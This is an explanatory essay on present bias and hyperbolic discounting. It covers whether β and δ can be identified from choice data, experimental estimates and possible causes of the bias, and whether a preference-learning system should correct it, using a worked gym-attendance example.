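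Suppose the gym offers members a treat for working out, and everyone agrees on what the treat will be worth on the day they get it. The treat doesn't change the effort of working out today. Adding a third person, Emma, makes the test harder. Like Carol, she would gain 20 from exercise, but she has no present bias (β = 1) and discounts at a constant δ of 0.5 per period. The table shows the value each person places on exercising when deciding whether to do it.

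| Person | Deciding on the day | Deciding one period ahead | On the day, with a treat worth 3 next period | On the day, with a treat worth 6 two periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol (β = 0.5, δ = 1, b = 20) | −2: skips | 4: commits | −0.5: skips | 1: exercises |
| David (β = 1, δ = 1, b = 10) | −2: skips | −2: declines | 1: exercises | 4: exercises |
| Emma (β = 1, δ = 0.5, b = 20) | −2: skips | −1: declines | −0.5: skips | −0.5: skips |

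The treat next period separates David from Carol and Emma. On the day of the workout it is worth 3βδ, which is 3 for him and 1.5 for each of them. It can't separate Carol from Emma, since both have a βδ of 0.5. To tell them apart, the observer needs the treat two periods later, which is worth 6βδ², or 3 for Carol and 1.5 for Emma. Abbring and colleagues prove more generally that two periods of data can reveal only the product βδ, so separating β from δ takes at least three.

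Real data rarely contain a reward that arrives in one distant period and changes nothing else. Abbring and colleagues apply their method to margarine purchases. A household that tends to stick with the brand it last bought has a reason to avoid brands that will be expensive later. Their exclusion restriction is that rival brands' prices don't affect how much the household enjoys the brand it buys today, although they do affect whether it wants to become attached to that brand. In an earlier study of the same purchases, Daljord, Dubé and Kong assumed exponential discounting and estimated a δ of 0.41 per week. Taken literally, this means that a pleasure four weeks away has about 3% of the weight of the same pleasure today. The estimate depends on the assumption that shoppers plan their margarine purchases a month ahead. It is easier to believe that few of them do than that people are so impatient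 in general.

Two suitable exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of pairs of β and δ that fit the data, but there may be more than one. In a problem that continues indefinitely, the upper limit is the square of the number of situations. The margarine model has 120 situations, so two restrictions could leave up to 14,400 pairs. Further restrictions reduce that number, and this model has thousands of restrictions.

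The more serious difficulty is precision. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people choosing over three periods, with β at 0.80 and δ at 0.50. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both numbers. They then drew 100 data sets with ordinary sampling error, and the estimates were spread along the curve where βδ = 0.40. The method estimated the product fairly well but was much worse at estimating β and δ separately. The two appear almost everywhere in the equations as a product, and the one term in which they enter differently tends to move with the others. When Abbring and colleagues fitted an exponential model to data from the same simulation, they got a δ of 0.40, so the present bias showed up as additional steady impatience.

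They found a similar problem with the margarine data, but the published draft omits those estimates because the surviving authors can no longer access the data. They also point to Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman's earlier work on lifetime saving, in which parameter values all along a similar curve fit nearly as well.

This matters little for a program that only predicts behaviour over a period or two, because those predictions depend mostly on the product βδ. But correcting for present bias requires separate estimates of β and δ. At one end of that curve, β is 1 and δ is 0.4, so there is no bias to remove and the person really is very impatient, while at the other end, β is 0.4 and δ is 1, so removing the bias leaves someone who doesn't discount at all. Smaller errors also matter. If the true δ is 0.5 and the program estimates 0.6, it will give a benefit ten periods away about six times the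 weight it should.

The results also assume that people foresee their own present bias. In a 2015 study of decisions about mammograms, Fang and Wang claimed that similar restrictions identify present bias even in people who only partly foresee it. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the main proof was wrong. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi have a valid result for partly naive people, but it covers a three-period model with particular restrictions, which they applied to the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets.

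### When the discount function is already known

Even if an observer learned Carol's discount function exactly, perhaps from a separate experiment, it would still be hard to advise her on how to act without her bias.

So far the observer has also known that a workout costs 12. Without that knowledge, the same choices can support opposite advice, even when the discounting is known. Suppose Carol's β is 0.5 and her log odds of exercising on the day are −2. A cost of 12 and a benefit of 20 would produce these odds, since 0.5 × 20 − 12 = −2. So would a cost of 3 and a benefit of 2, since 0.5 × 2 − 3 = −2. With β set to 1 to remove the present bias, exercise is worth 20 − 12 = 8 to her in the first case and 2 − 3 = −1 in the second.

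Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is nearly unavoidable. Their Theorems 6 and 7 describe exactly which reward functions an observer can't tell apart, for sophisticated and naive softmax choosers respectively. Softmax choices depend only on differences in value, so adding the same amount to the value of every option in a situation doesn't change the choices. Two reward functions therefore produce identical behaviour exactly when the values they give to the options differ by an amount that depends only on the situation. Skalse and Abate have no exact description for resolute choosers, whose actions can depend on how much time has passed.

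A similar ambiguity was already known for exponential discounters, and it is often harmless. A program can learn a wrong reward function that fits the choices, use it with the same discount factor in the same environment, and still find the best policy. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the program uses the learned rewards with a different discount function.

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 8 that if two discount functions differ at some delay the environment could contain, there is an environment in which every reward function can be replaced by another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. The replacement may also have a different best policy under exponential discounting. To construct it, they consider a person who chooses between a reward now and a path that leads to a reward t steps later. They add x to the immediate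 reward and x/d(t) to the later one, where d(t) is the weight she gives to a delay of t. Both options gain x in her valuation, so she chooses as before. For anyone who weighs that delay differently, one option gains more than the other, and a large enough positive or negative x reverses which is best.

Theorem 8 guarantees only that some such environment exists, and it might be an odd one. Theorem 9 applies to every environment in which the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one later situation before the end, which covers nearly all of them. But it requires the two discount functions to differ at the first step. A similar construction makes arriving in some situation better by x and whatever happens next worse by x/d(1), so the two changes cancel for the person observed. In the second account of Carol, the workout is 9 units less unpleasant and its benefit is 9/0.5 =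 18 units smaller.

Correcting present bias always meets the condition about the first step, because it changes the weight on the next period from βδ to δ. Theorem 9 does not cover cases such as replacing hyperbolic discounting at k = 1 with exponential discounting at δ = 0.5, since both give the next period a weight of one half and differ only in later periods. Theorem 8 still covers those cases.

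The proofs also assume that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Without a limit, hyperbolic weights can add up to infinity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without bound. This restriction is mild for one person's life, but it would matter more in extending the theorems to a line of descendants with no known end.

The theorems also don't show that a program will usually get Carol wrong. They prove that a rival reward function exists, but that function may be absurd. A rival in which the workout is barely unpleasant and brings almost no benefit is plausible, though, since many people would describe their own exercise that way. Ruling it out for Carol requires knowing how unpleasant she finds the workout, and that information has to come from a source other than her gym record.

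### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the person is trying to get what she values, apart from a bias of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, including all her biases and good sense. An observer sees only the behaviour.

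For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. One example is a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are. A person's behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on how bad the consequences of this ignorance could be. Whatever an AI system does for the person, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible, and the person's behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

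Scientists meet this sort of problem all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Then they construct three explanations that fit any behaviour, which for the smoker would run as follows:

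- She values nothing, and her planner simply makes her smoke.
- She is perfectly rational from one moment to the next, and the only thing she values is doing whatever she does.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. She values not doing what she does, and always picks the worst option.

These explanations are all short, though none is a serious account of a smoker. Any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, and these three add almost nothing to that description. A sensible explanation (she wants to be healthy, discounts hyperbolically and is addicted to nicotine) also contains information about which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will therefore be longer, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They also argue that reversing all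 the values and the planner's aims in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what she wants from what she wants to avoid.

They acknowledge that this argument has a weak point, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest by giving it a one-character name. The claims hold for "reasonable" languages, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable", so they call the key propositions semi-formal.

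A milder version of the problem arises without strange planners. David's description fits the record of skipped workouts as well as Carol's does, and is simpler because it needs no present bias. An analyst who prefers the model with fewer parameters will conclude that everyone who skips the gym is like David. That conclusion is a substantive judgment about people's values, even if the analyst considers it good statistical practice.

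Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. They already assume the observer knows how she would act in every situation, and the three explanations still fit. They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about a person's rewards or her planner, which no observation could supply. They don't think the task is hopeless, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Behaviour can't be the whole basis for that agreement, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

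This result is much more sweeping than the econometric ones, but I think it is less worrying in practice, because nobody building a health app will seriously consider that its users are anti-rational.

 The realistic danger lies among the ordinary explanations, such as Carol's and David's, which are all plausible and lead to different advice.

### Assumptions and data that narrow the answer

Econometricians usually respond by making assumptions and stating them. Rawat and Rust describe the most common assumption, an "anchor action" whose reward the analyst claims to know in every situation. If the discount factor and the person's beliefs are also known, the anchor lets the analyst recover all the other rewards exactly. In their model of people who read serialised fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang use the option to stop reading as the anchor and give it a reward of zero.

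A wrong anchor causes errors that no test of fit will detect. For a smoker, the natural anchor is abstaining, with its utility set to zero. But abstaining is unpleasant for someone in withdrawal, so the model would count her relief from withdrawal as enjoyment of cigarettes. It would predict her smoking perfectly but underestimate how much a nicotine patch could help her.

Another reply is to watch people in varied environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that two environments are enough to identify a person's rewards, up to a constant, if her actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The gym's treats work on the same principle. But the proof assumes exponential discounting, as Skalse and Abate point out, so it doesn't directly cover someone like Carol. It also assumes that the person's rewards are the same in both environments, which is plausible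 when a shop changes its prices but less so when a smoker moves out of a house full of smokers.

Data on people with different planning horizons can also help. Rawat and Rust report a result by Yao and colleagues (2024) that observing experts who look ahead by different amounts identifies both their rewards and their discount factors. Roughly, a benefit that arrives in five periods can influence someone who plans ten periods ahead but not someone who plans three, so comparing their choices shows how much the benefit counts. The comparison works if the experts want the same thing, as two taxi drivers heading for the same airport do. Carol and David want different things, and the observer can't assume otherwise because it is trying to find out whether they do.

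Some questions can be answered without telling impatience from not caring. If the gym made the workout itself 3 units less unpleasant, the value of exercising on the day would rise from −2 to 1 for Carol, David and Emma alike. A program could predict that without knowing anyone's β. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that whole classes of predictions can be made this way. Whether Carol ought to exercise can't be settled this way, because it depends on how large her benefit is.

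Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for preference reversals directly, as laboratory experiments do, and for people's willingness to restrict their own later choices. They knew of no one who had yet formally used this willingness, known as demand for commitment, to identify a model of this type.

Advance choices also require an assumption to tell Carol from David, namely that the workout's costs and benefits are the same whether a person commits to it in advance or decides on the day. Suppose David expects a workout to cost him 9, but on the day it costs 12 because he is tired. He signs up in advance because the workout seems worth 10 − 9 = 1, then skips it because it is now worth 10 − 12 = −2. His choices look just like Carol's reversal, although his β is 1. Abbring and colleagues make the same point about Richard Thaler's version of the classic reversal, which uses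 apples instead of money. Someone who happens to be hungry today could choose one apple now over two tomorrow without any present bias. Theorem 9 also applies to environments that contain commitments, because a reward function may give a workout a different cost when the person has committed to it.

Demand for commitment is harder to explain without present bias. If David knew that his energy varied from day to day, he would want to keep his options open and would have to be paid to give them up. A sophisticated Carol would pay up to 4 to commit herself to exercising. A naive Carol would pay nothing, because she expects to exercise anyway, so a refusal to pay doesn't show that someone has no present bias. An observer would learn more by asking Carol what she plans to do and what she would pay to make sure of it, and then watching what she does.

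Carol would pay up to 4 in advance to be bound to the workout, and on the day she would pay up to 2 to be released from it. She would make both choices with her own resources and full knowledge of the facts. Even if a full set of answers lets a program learn both figures precisely, the program still needs a reason from outside those answers to act on one figure rather than the other.

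## What do studies of people show about present bias and its causes?

Carol, who skips a worthwhile workout, was given a β of 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy. Averages across experiments are much higher, between about 0.88 and 1, and depend a good deal on whether the experiment uses money or unpleasant work.

### Money and work

Most experiments on time preference ask people to choose between sums of money at different dates. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 60% of the 222 papers found in a search of the field used this method. The method measures impatience about welfare only if people spend the money on the day they get it. Suppose someone badly wants a good dinner tonight and can have $100 today or $110 next week. If she has savings, she can use them to pay for dinner, wait for the $110 and end up $10 richer, however impatient she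 is for the dinner. Cohen and colleagues argue that only people without savings or credit, or people who never look ahead, would consume every payment as it arrives.

Unlike money, an hour of work can't be put in the bank, so in *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people schedule tedious tasks. They also ran a companion experiment with money. They found significant present bias over work but very little time inconsistency over money.

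Both experiments used the convex time budget, a method that Andreoni and Sprenger introduced in 2012. A person splits a budget between two dates, at an exchange rate that the experimenter varies. She makes some splits when both dates are in the future and others when the earlier date is today. Her δ and the rate at which work becomes more tiring affect both kinds of split, so if she assigns less work to the earlier date when it is today, the experimenter can attribute the difference to β.

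The shifts are small. Suppose someone has 50 tasks to divide between two days, the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the square of the number of tasks, and δ is 1. If she plans ahead, she assigns 25 to each day. If she decides on the first day, she minimises x² + β(50 − x)², where x is the number of tasks she does that day, so x/(50 − x) = β. With β at 0.9, she does 23.7 tasks on the first day and leaves 26.3 for the second. Experimenters have to detect a difference of little more than one task, which is partly why they ask each person so many questions (22 on average in the studies that estimate β).

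### The average, with and without publication bias

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. About 77% of them were below 1. The table gives averages from the 2019 version of the paper, which leaves out three estimates that had an unusually large influence on the results.

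| How the average is calculated | All studies | Money | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for differences between studies | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Giving precise estimates more weight | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Corrected by estimating which results go unpublished | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Corrected by using only the most precise studies | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Corrected by extrapolating to a perfectly precise study | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

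The last three rows deal with publication bias. Researchers who expect to find present bias may not publish an experiment that finds none. Imprecise experiments produce both very high and very low values of β by chance, so if only the low ones are published, the less precise published estimates will be lower than the more precise ones. Imai and colleagues found this pattern, and it was strongest in the studies of work. The method in the last row fits a line to the estimates and extends it to a hypothetical study with no sampling error.

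With that method, even the bias over work nearly disappears. Imai and colleagues report a corrected β for work of 0.90 to 0.93, a range that excludes this result. They have some reason to discount it, since no correction method performs best on every kind of data. But they had only 24 estimates for work, from nine studies, which is probably too few to show which correction is right. For money, all the corrections give a β close to 1.

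Suppose β for unpleasant effort is 0.88, and a workout lowers welfare by 12 units now but brings a benefit later. A person with this β wrongly skips the workout only when the benefit is between 12 and about 13.6 units. With Carol's β of 0.5, the range would be 12 to 24. So at the measured values, present bias changes a one-off decision only when the options were already fairly close.

A slight present bias can lead to a large loss when someone faces the same decision repeatedly. Suppose a naive person with a β of 0.88 has to do a task once. Doing it lowers her welfare by 12 units, and each day of delay lowers her later welfare by 1.5 units. She weighs doing it today as a loss of 12 and doing it tomorrow as a loss of 0.88 × (12 + 1.5), or about 11.9, so she puts it off. The next day she reasons the same way. After a month she has lost 45 units by avoiding a loss of 12. A smoker who always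 plans to quit next week could be in this position, even with a β that looks harmless in the laboratory.

A program could not simply take its β from these averages, or even from a test of the person concerned. Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference and self-control almost always explain less than 5% of the differences between people in behaviour such as saving. They expect better measures to help only somewhat, because many other things affect such behaviour.

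### Immediacy and certainty

The low averages for money may partly reflect how experimenters define "now". Many deliver even the "immediate" payment some hours after the session, so that early and late payments are equally convenient. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela tested whether this matters in *How Soon is Now?*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya that paid same-day money either straight after the session or at the close of the business day. In the meta-analysis, studies that paid by the end of the session found more present bias than studies that promised payment some time that day. Imai and colleagues also mention work by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. If present bias fades within hours, a model that counts time in days or weeks will miss much of it.

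People's finances may also affect whether they show present bias for money. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, found strong present bias for both food and money among 697 low-income Chinese high-school students. They suggest that earlier studies may have found none for money because better-off participants had no serious self-control problems. Another possible explanation, based on the argument about savings, is that a teenager with no savings probably spends a payment when it arrives, so her choices about money are close to choices about consumption.

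Reddinger (2025) raises another doubt about the standard estimates. Experimenters usually ask for many choices and then carry out one at random, so each choice has only a small chance of counting. Reddinger had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the work and again when it was imminent, and made one of the choices certain to take effect. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain. Everyday choices, such as buying a donut, also have certain consequences, so if other researchers replicate this result, the usual experiments understate the bias that matters outside the laboratory.

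Cerrone (2026) also found a lower β than the meta-analysis did. Over three days, 115 people typed strings of characters for a few pence per job, choosing each day how many jobs to do that day and how many to do later. All the pay arrived on the evening of the third day, so on the first day the work was immediate but the pay was two days away, while on the third day both were immediate. By comparing the days, Cerrone could estimate present bias separately for work and for money in the same people.

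Participants assigned 14% more tasks to future workdays than to the present one. Estimates of β, which is below 1 when people are present-biased, ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for work, depending on the statistical model. For money they ranged from 0.95 to 1.09, and roughly as many people were biased towards later money as towards earlier money.

Cerrone also had people predict their own later choices, with a small payment for accuracy. Participants expected to assign about 3.1 more tasks to future days than to the present one, but the actual difference was 4.2. They foresaw about three-quarters of the shift, so they were neither naive nor sophisticated in the strict sense. The stakes were tiny (about 35 pence a day for the tasks), and 23 of the 138 people recruited dropped out. If the dropouts were the worst procrastinators, the true bias is larger than the measured one.

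### Do people pay to restrict themselves?

Cohen and colleagues cite field studies, including Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's on savings and Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan's on work, as evidence that people sometimes take up devices whose only purpose is to limit their own choices. This is hard to explain without present bias, so it looks like good evidence that the people who take them up have the bias and know it.

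However, commitment devices don't always help the people who take them up. The field experiment in *When Commitment Fails* offered randomly chosen low-income people a savings account in which they set their own instalment plan and the penalty for missing it. Average bank savings rose a great deal, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to hold them to the plan.

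People who only partly foresee their bias could easily make this mistake. In the earlier gym example, a fine of 2 was enough to get the member to exercise. If she underestimates her bias and picks a fine of 0.5, she still goes home and pays the fine on top of the membership fee, which leaves her worse off than with no contract.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, cast doubt on whether demand for commitment reveals present bias. They offered gym users contracts that penalised them for missing a target and brought no financial gain. Some contracts were for going to the gym more, and others for going less. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Someone who wants help to exercise has no obvious use for a contract that penalises her for exercising, so many of these people were probably confused, careless or inclined to agree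 to whatever the experimenter offered.

In a separate task, Carrera and colleagues also measured how time-inconsistent the experiment's 1,248 participants were, and how aware they were of it. Neither was closely related to who took the contracts. When people were given information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Simple models suggest the opposite, since someone who learns that she is likely to stay at home should be keener to bind herself. But she may also realise that she would stay at home despite the contract and pay the penalty.

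The contracts increased exercise, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them left people worse off overall, and that a subsidy for each visit could have produced the same average increase more efficiently.

This weakens one of the better ways to tell Carol from David, who skips the gym because he would gain little from it but might accept a contract by mistake. An observer who sees Carol accept a contract should at least check whether she would also accept the opposite contract, and whether she does what she signed up for.

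### A taste for the present

Even a perfect measurement of someone's discount function would not show why it has that shape. At least four causes could make Carol give a later benefit half the weight of an immediate one, so that the workout's benefit of 20 counts as only 10, less than the effort of 12.

Economists usually interpret β as Carol caring more about what she feels now. Cohen and colleagues quote David Hume, who wrote in 1738 that distant goods are easy to rank correctly until they come close and "a new inclination to the present good springs up". The experiments on work fit this account fairly well. They find that people show more present bias about direct experiences than about money, and that they revise their plans when the work is imminent.

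If this is the cause, Carol has made no error of fact or arithmetic. She may be expressing a value, though one she doesn't hold when she plans ahead. An estimate of β doesn't show that Hume was right to call this tendency a "natural infirmity".

### A risk that the reward never arrives

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) gives an earlier and simpler version of Schultheis and colleagues' explanation that people discount a reward because it might disappear. If the risk is a constant λ per unit of time (the hazard rate), the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). Someone who cares only about expected value should multiply the reward by this probability. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) gives the example of an offer that has a 60% chance of being honoured and so is worth 60% of the reward. If she knows λ, she discounts exponentially.

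Usually she doesn't know λ. In Sozou's account, her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution. If its mean is k, she has to average the survival chance over every value that λ might take:

∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

The integral runs from zero to infinity, and the result is the hyperbolic discount function.

A simpler example shows why the curve flattens. Suppose that half of all promises are completely safe and the other half have a 50% chance of failing each day. A new promise has a 75% chance of surviving the first day. Two-thirds of the promises that survive are safe, so their average chance of surviving the second day is 83%. For those that survive the second day, the chance of surviving the third is 90%. The risk of each promise never changes, but the risky ones tend to fail early. In Sozou's model, the expected risk starts at k and falls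 to k/(1 + kt) for a reward that has lasted until time t. If k is 10% a day, the expected risk falls to 2.5% a day after thirty days.

Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend this model to people who aren't risk-neutral. They show that exponential discounters who doubt that an experimenter will pay them can look hyperbolic, and that more risk-tolerant people will typically look more hyperbolic. An analyst could therefore mistake distrust combined with risk tolerance for present bias.

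When the risk is real, this kind of discounting is correct. If half of all exercise programmes had no benefit, Carol's expected benefit would be 10 and she would be right to stay at home. An assistant that persuaded her to go would make her worse off on average. If she has overestimated the risk, her mistake is factual, and better information could correct it without changing what she cares about.

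Risk is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Sozou's model, a person who keeps learning from the fact that the reward is still on offer sticks to her plans, whereas people in the experiments on work change theirs. Andreoni and Sprenger gave participants the researcher's business card so that they could complain if a payment failed to arrive, and many later experimenters did likewise. If distrust caused the bias, precautions like these should bring β closer to 1. But in Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis, β was lower in money experiments that dealt with uncertainty about payment, although this result depended on which other features of the studies they took into account. They think distrust makes little difference to the estimates.

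People might still follow a habit they learned where promises were often broken. Someone who grew up with unreliable employers could keep choosing cash today, even when she trusts the experimenter. The habit would make sense with those employers but not in the experiment, and the experimenter's business card might not be enough to change it.

### Noisy foresight

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson have proposed a model in which people don't discount the future at all but see it unclearly. Suppose Carol tries to imagine how much good a workout will do her. Her impression equals the true benefit plus random noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, as σ²t. Before imagining anything, she expects benefits of this kind to average μ and to vary around that average with variance v. A statistician who wanted the best estimate would not take her impression at face value.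 He would move it towards μ, and further the noisier it is:

best estimate = μ + D(t) × (impression − μ), where D(t) = v/(v + σ²t) = 1/(1 + (σ²/v)t)

If μ is zero, her estimate of a benefit is on average D(t) times its true size. This is hyperbolic discounting again, with k equal to σ²/v. When the noise after one period is as large as the natural variation in benefits, she estimates a benefit of 20 that is one period away as 10 on average.

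The result depends on what she expected beforehand. If she already believes workouts bring a benefit of about 15, her average estimate is 15 + 0.5 × (20 − 15) = 17.5, and she exercises. Noisy foresight makes her undervalue later outcomes that are better than she expected and overvalue those that are worse.

Carol underestimates the benefits of exercise, but she has made the best use of poor information about the future, and her values are perfectly patient. A reliable forecast of those benefits should therefore change her mind. She would also have no reason to bind herself in advance, because she expects to judge better on the day than she can now. If she accepted a commitment contract under this model, she would be doing so for some other reason or by mistake.

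### Difficulty in weighing delays

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether the hyperbolic pattern appears even without a delay. They first asked people how much delayed payments were worth to them. Then they asked people to value immediate payments that involved no risk but required the same kind of calculation. Each payment was, in effect, a sum reduced by a fixed percentage a certain number of times. The correct values follow an exponential curve, however patient the person is. People's answers instead followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as their answers about delayed payments.

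For example, suppose that $100 shrinks by 5% at each step, and that someone who finds the calculation difficult moves every answer 30% of the way towards $50.

| Number of steps | Correct value | Her answer | Shrinkage per step that her answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95.00 | $81.50 | 18.5% |
| 12 | $54.04 | $52.83 | 5.2% |
| 36 | $15.78 | $26.04 | 3.7% |

An analyst who treated the steps as months would wrongly conclude that she is very impatient about next month and quite patient about the next three years, when she has only made arithmetic errors.

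Enke and colleagues also found a stronger hyperbolic pattern in people whose choices were inconsistent, people who said they were unsure of their answers, and people who faced a deliberately more complicated version of the task. They conclude that such mistakes would produce hyperbolic choices even if everyone's underlying discounting were exponential. Noisy foresight can't explain the results of the tasks without delay, because nothing in those tasks happens in the future.

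This is strong evidence about money, but it is less clear that difficulty also explains why people put off work. In experiments on work, a person decides how to split the same tasks in advance and again on the day, and the calculation is no harder the second time. If difficulty were the only problem, it should distort both answers in much the same way, so it doesn't explain why the second answer systematically shifts work away from today.

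### Telling the causes apart

The four explanations make different predictions about what else Carol would do.

| Why the later benefit gets half weight | Does she change her plan on the day? | Would she pay to bind herself? | Does the pattern appear without delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for the present | Yes | Yes, if she foresees the change | No |
| Unknown risk | No, if she keeps learning about the risk | No | No |
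| Noisy foresight | Yes, as her view of the near future sharpens | No | No |
| Difficult calculation | Not systematically, if the sum is equally hard | No | Yes |

On current evidence, difficulty with calculation explains a good part of the hyperbolic curve for money, and a preference for the present probably explains more of the bias in choices about work and food. Several causes may operate in one person. For example, someone could value her comfort today, distrust a promise of future health, and misjudge how small benefits add up over thirty years.

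A program could learn more about why people choose to be paid sooner by changing one thing at a time. If Carol turns down a later payment, the program could guarantee the payment, show her what it comes to after interest, or describe what others in her position gained by waiting. Changing her mind after the guarantee would suggest that she had been worried about risk, and changing it after the calculation would suggest that she had trouble with the sum. If she understands and believes all of this but still wants the smaller reward now, a preference for the present becomes the more likely explanation.

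## Is present bias a mistake that a learning system should correct?

Carol would pay 4 units in advance to be bound to a workout, but on the day she would pay 2 units to be released. A system that has learned both preferences must still choose which one to act on. Because the workout affects only Carol, that choice depends on what would be good for her and who should judge that.

### The long-run criterion

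Many economists who study self-control side with Carol's earlier view. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for judging a person's welfare by her preferences before any of the options becomes immediate. Under this long-run criterion, which sets β to 1, Carol gains 20 − 12 = 8 from the workout and ought to go. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed standard for welfare, and that some at first thought nobody should make welfare judgments about people with inconsistent preferences. They advise stating the standard openly and checking whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

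An older standard, the Pareto criterion, approves a change only if the person would favour it from the viewpoint of every date. Carol disagrees with herself about a single workout, so the criterion doesn't approve it, but it does approve a policy of going every day over never going. On the first day, that day's workout is worth −2 to her and each later one is worth 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 4. One later workout is therefore enough to make the habit worth having, even though she would rather skip that day's workout. On later days she also gets the benefit of the previous workout, so she would still favour the habit. David loses 2 from every workout, so he would reject the habit at the start.

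Carol would most like to skip today's workout and work out every day from tomorrow. She thinks so every day, so she never works out. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the Pareto and long-run criteria frequently give the same answer, as they do for Carol's habit. The dispute about correction is therefore mostly limited to single choices, such as one workout or one cigarette, where she gains by one of her own views and loses by the other.

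### Regret and temporal neutrality

Supporters of correction also point out that people criticise their own choices, so nobody has to impose that judgment on them. *Optimal sin taxes* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2006) considers taxing unhealthy foods that people may eat too much of "by their own reckoning". Most American smokers say they want to quit.

Regret is weaker evidence than a wish to quit, though. Suppose a dessert gives someone 12 units of pleasure tonight and 8 units of discomfort tomorrow. It is worth eating even with no present bias (β = 1). But by tomorrow only the discomfort is left, so if she cares only about the present and the future, she will wish she had refused it. She would regret every pleasure that caused later discomfort, including those worth having. A wish formed in advance doesn't have this problem, because the pleasure and the discomfort are both still to come.

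Philosophers have a more general argument, which doesn't depend on what anyone regrets. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. This is temporal neutrality. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain next Wednesday. The agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, so the day of the week looks like an arbitrary reason to ignore it. A defender of neutrality says the same about "later". (The comparison isn't perfect, since almost everyone feels the pull of the near and nobody feels the pull of Tuesdays.)

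Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, in *Against Time Bias* (2015), extend the argument to the past. Philosophers have tended to condemn favouring the near future over the distant future, but to allow people to care more about future pains than past ones. Greene and Sullivan argue that this difference in treatment is unjustified. If they are right, the person who regrets the dessert is also making a mistake, because she ignores last night's pleasure.

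### Why remove β and keep δ?

These arguments support different corrections. Removing β is enough if the problem is that Carol's preferences at different times conflict, but the system must also remove δ if the problem is that she gives equal welfare less weight because it comes later.

The long-run criterion and temporal neutrality differ greatly over a lifetime. A twenty-year-old with no present bias and a δ of 0.96 per year gives her welfare at sixty-five a weight of 0.96⁴⁵, or about 0.16. If she could give up 10 units of welfare now to gain 30 at sixty-five, she would value the gain at about 4.8 and refuse. Her refusal is correct under the long-run criterion, but under temporal neutrality it is a loss of 20 units.

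Keeping δ is a principled choice if the aim is to carry out a person's own settled view, since she discounts at that rate from every viewpoint. It is hard to defend if the aim is to make her life go as well as possible. O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves dropped δ in their work on adolescents, where they thought an outsider should not discount at all.

Parfit offered a reason to leave some discounting alone. A twenty-year-old shares few memories, plans and traits with the woman she will be at sixty-five, and he thought she could therefore rationally care less about that woman. But he also suggested that great imprudence may be morally wrong, much as harming another person is. A system acting on that suggestion would be protecting the older woman from the younger one, so its actions could no longer be justified as helping the younger one get what she wants.

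Present bias is also hard to correct in practice if a person's discounting is truly hyperbolic. Her yearly discount rate keeps falling as the delay grows, so removing present bias doesn't leave a single δ. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, critics of paternalism who wrote *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), object that inconsistent discounting doesn't by itself show which of a person's rates is right.

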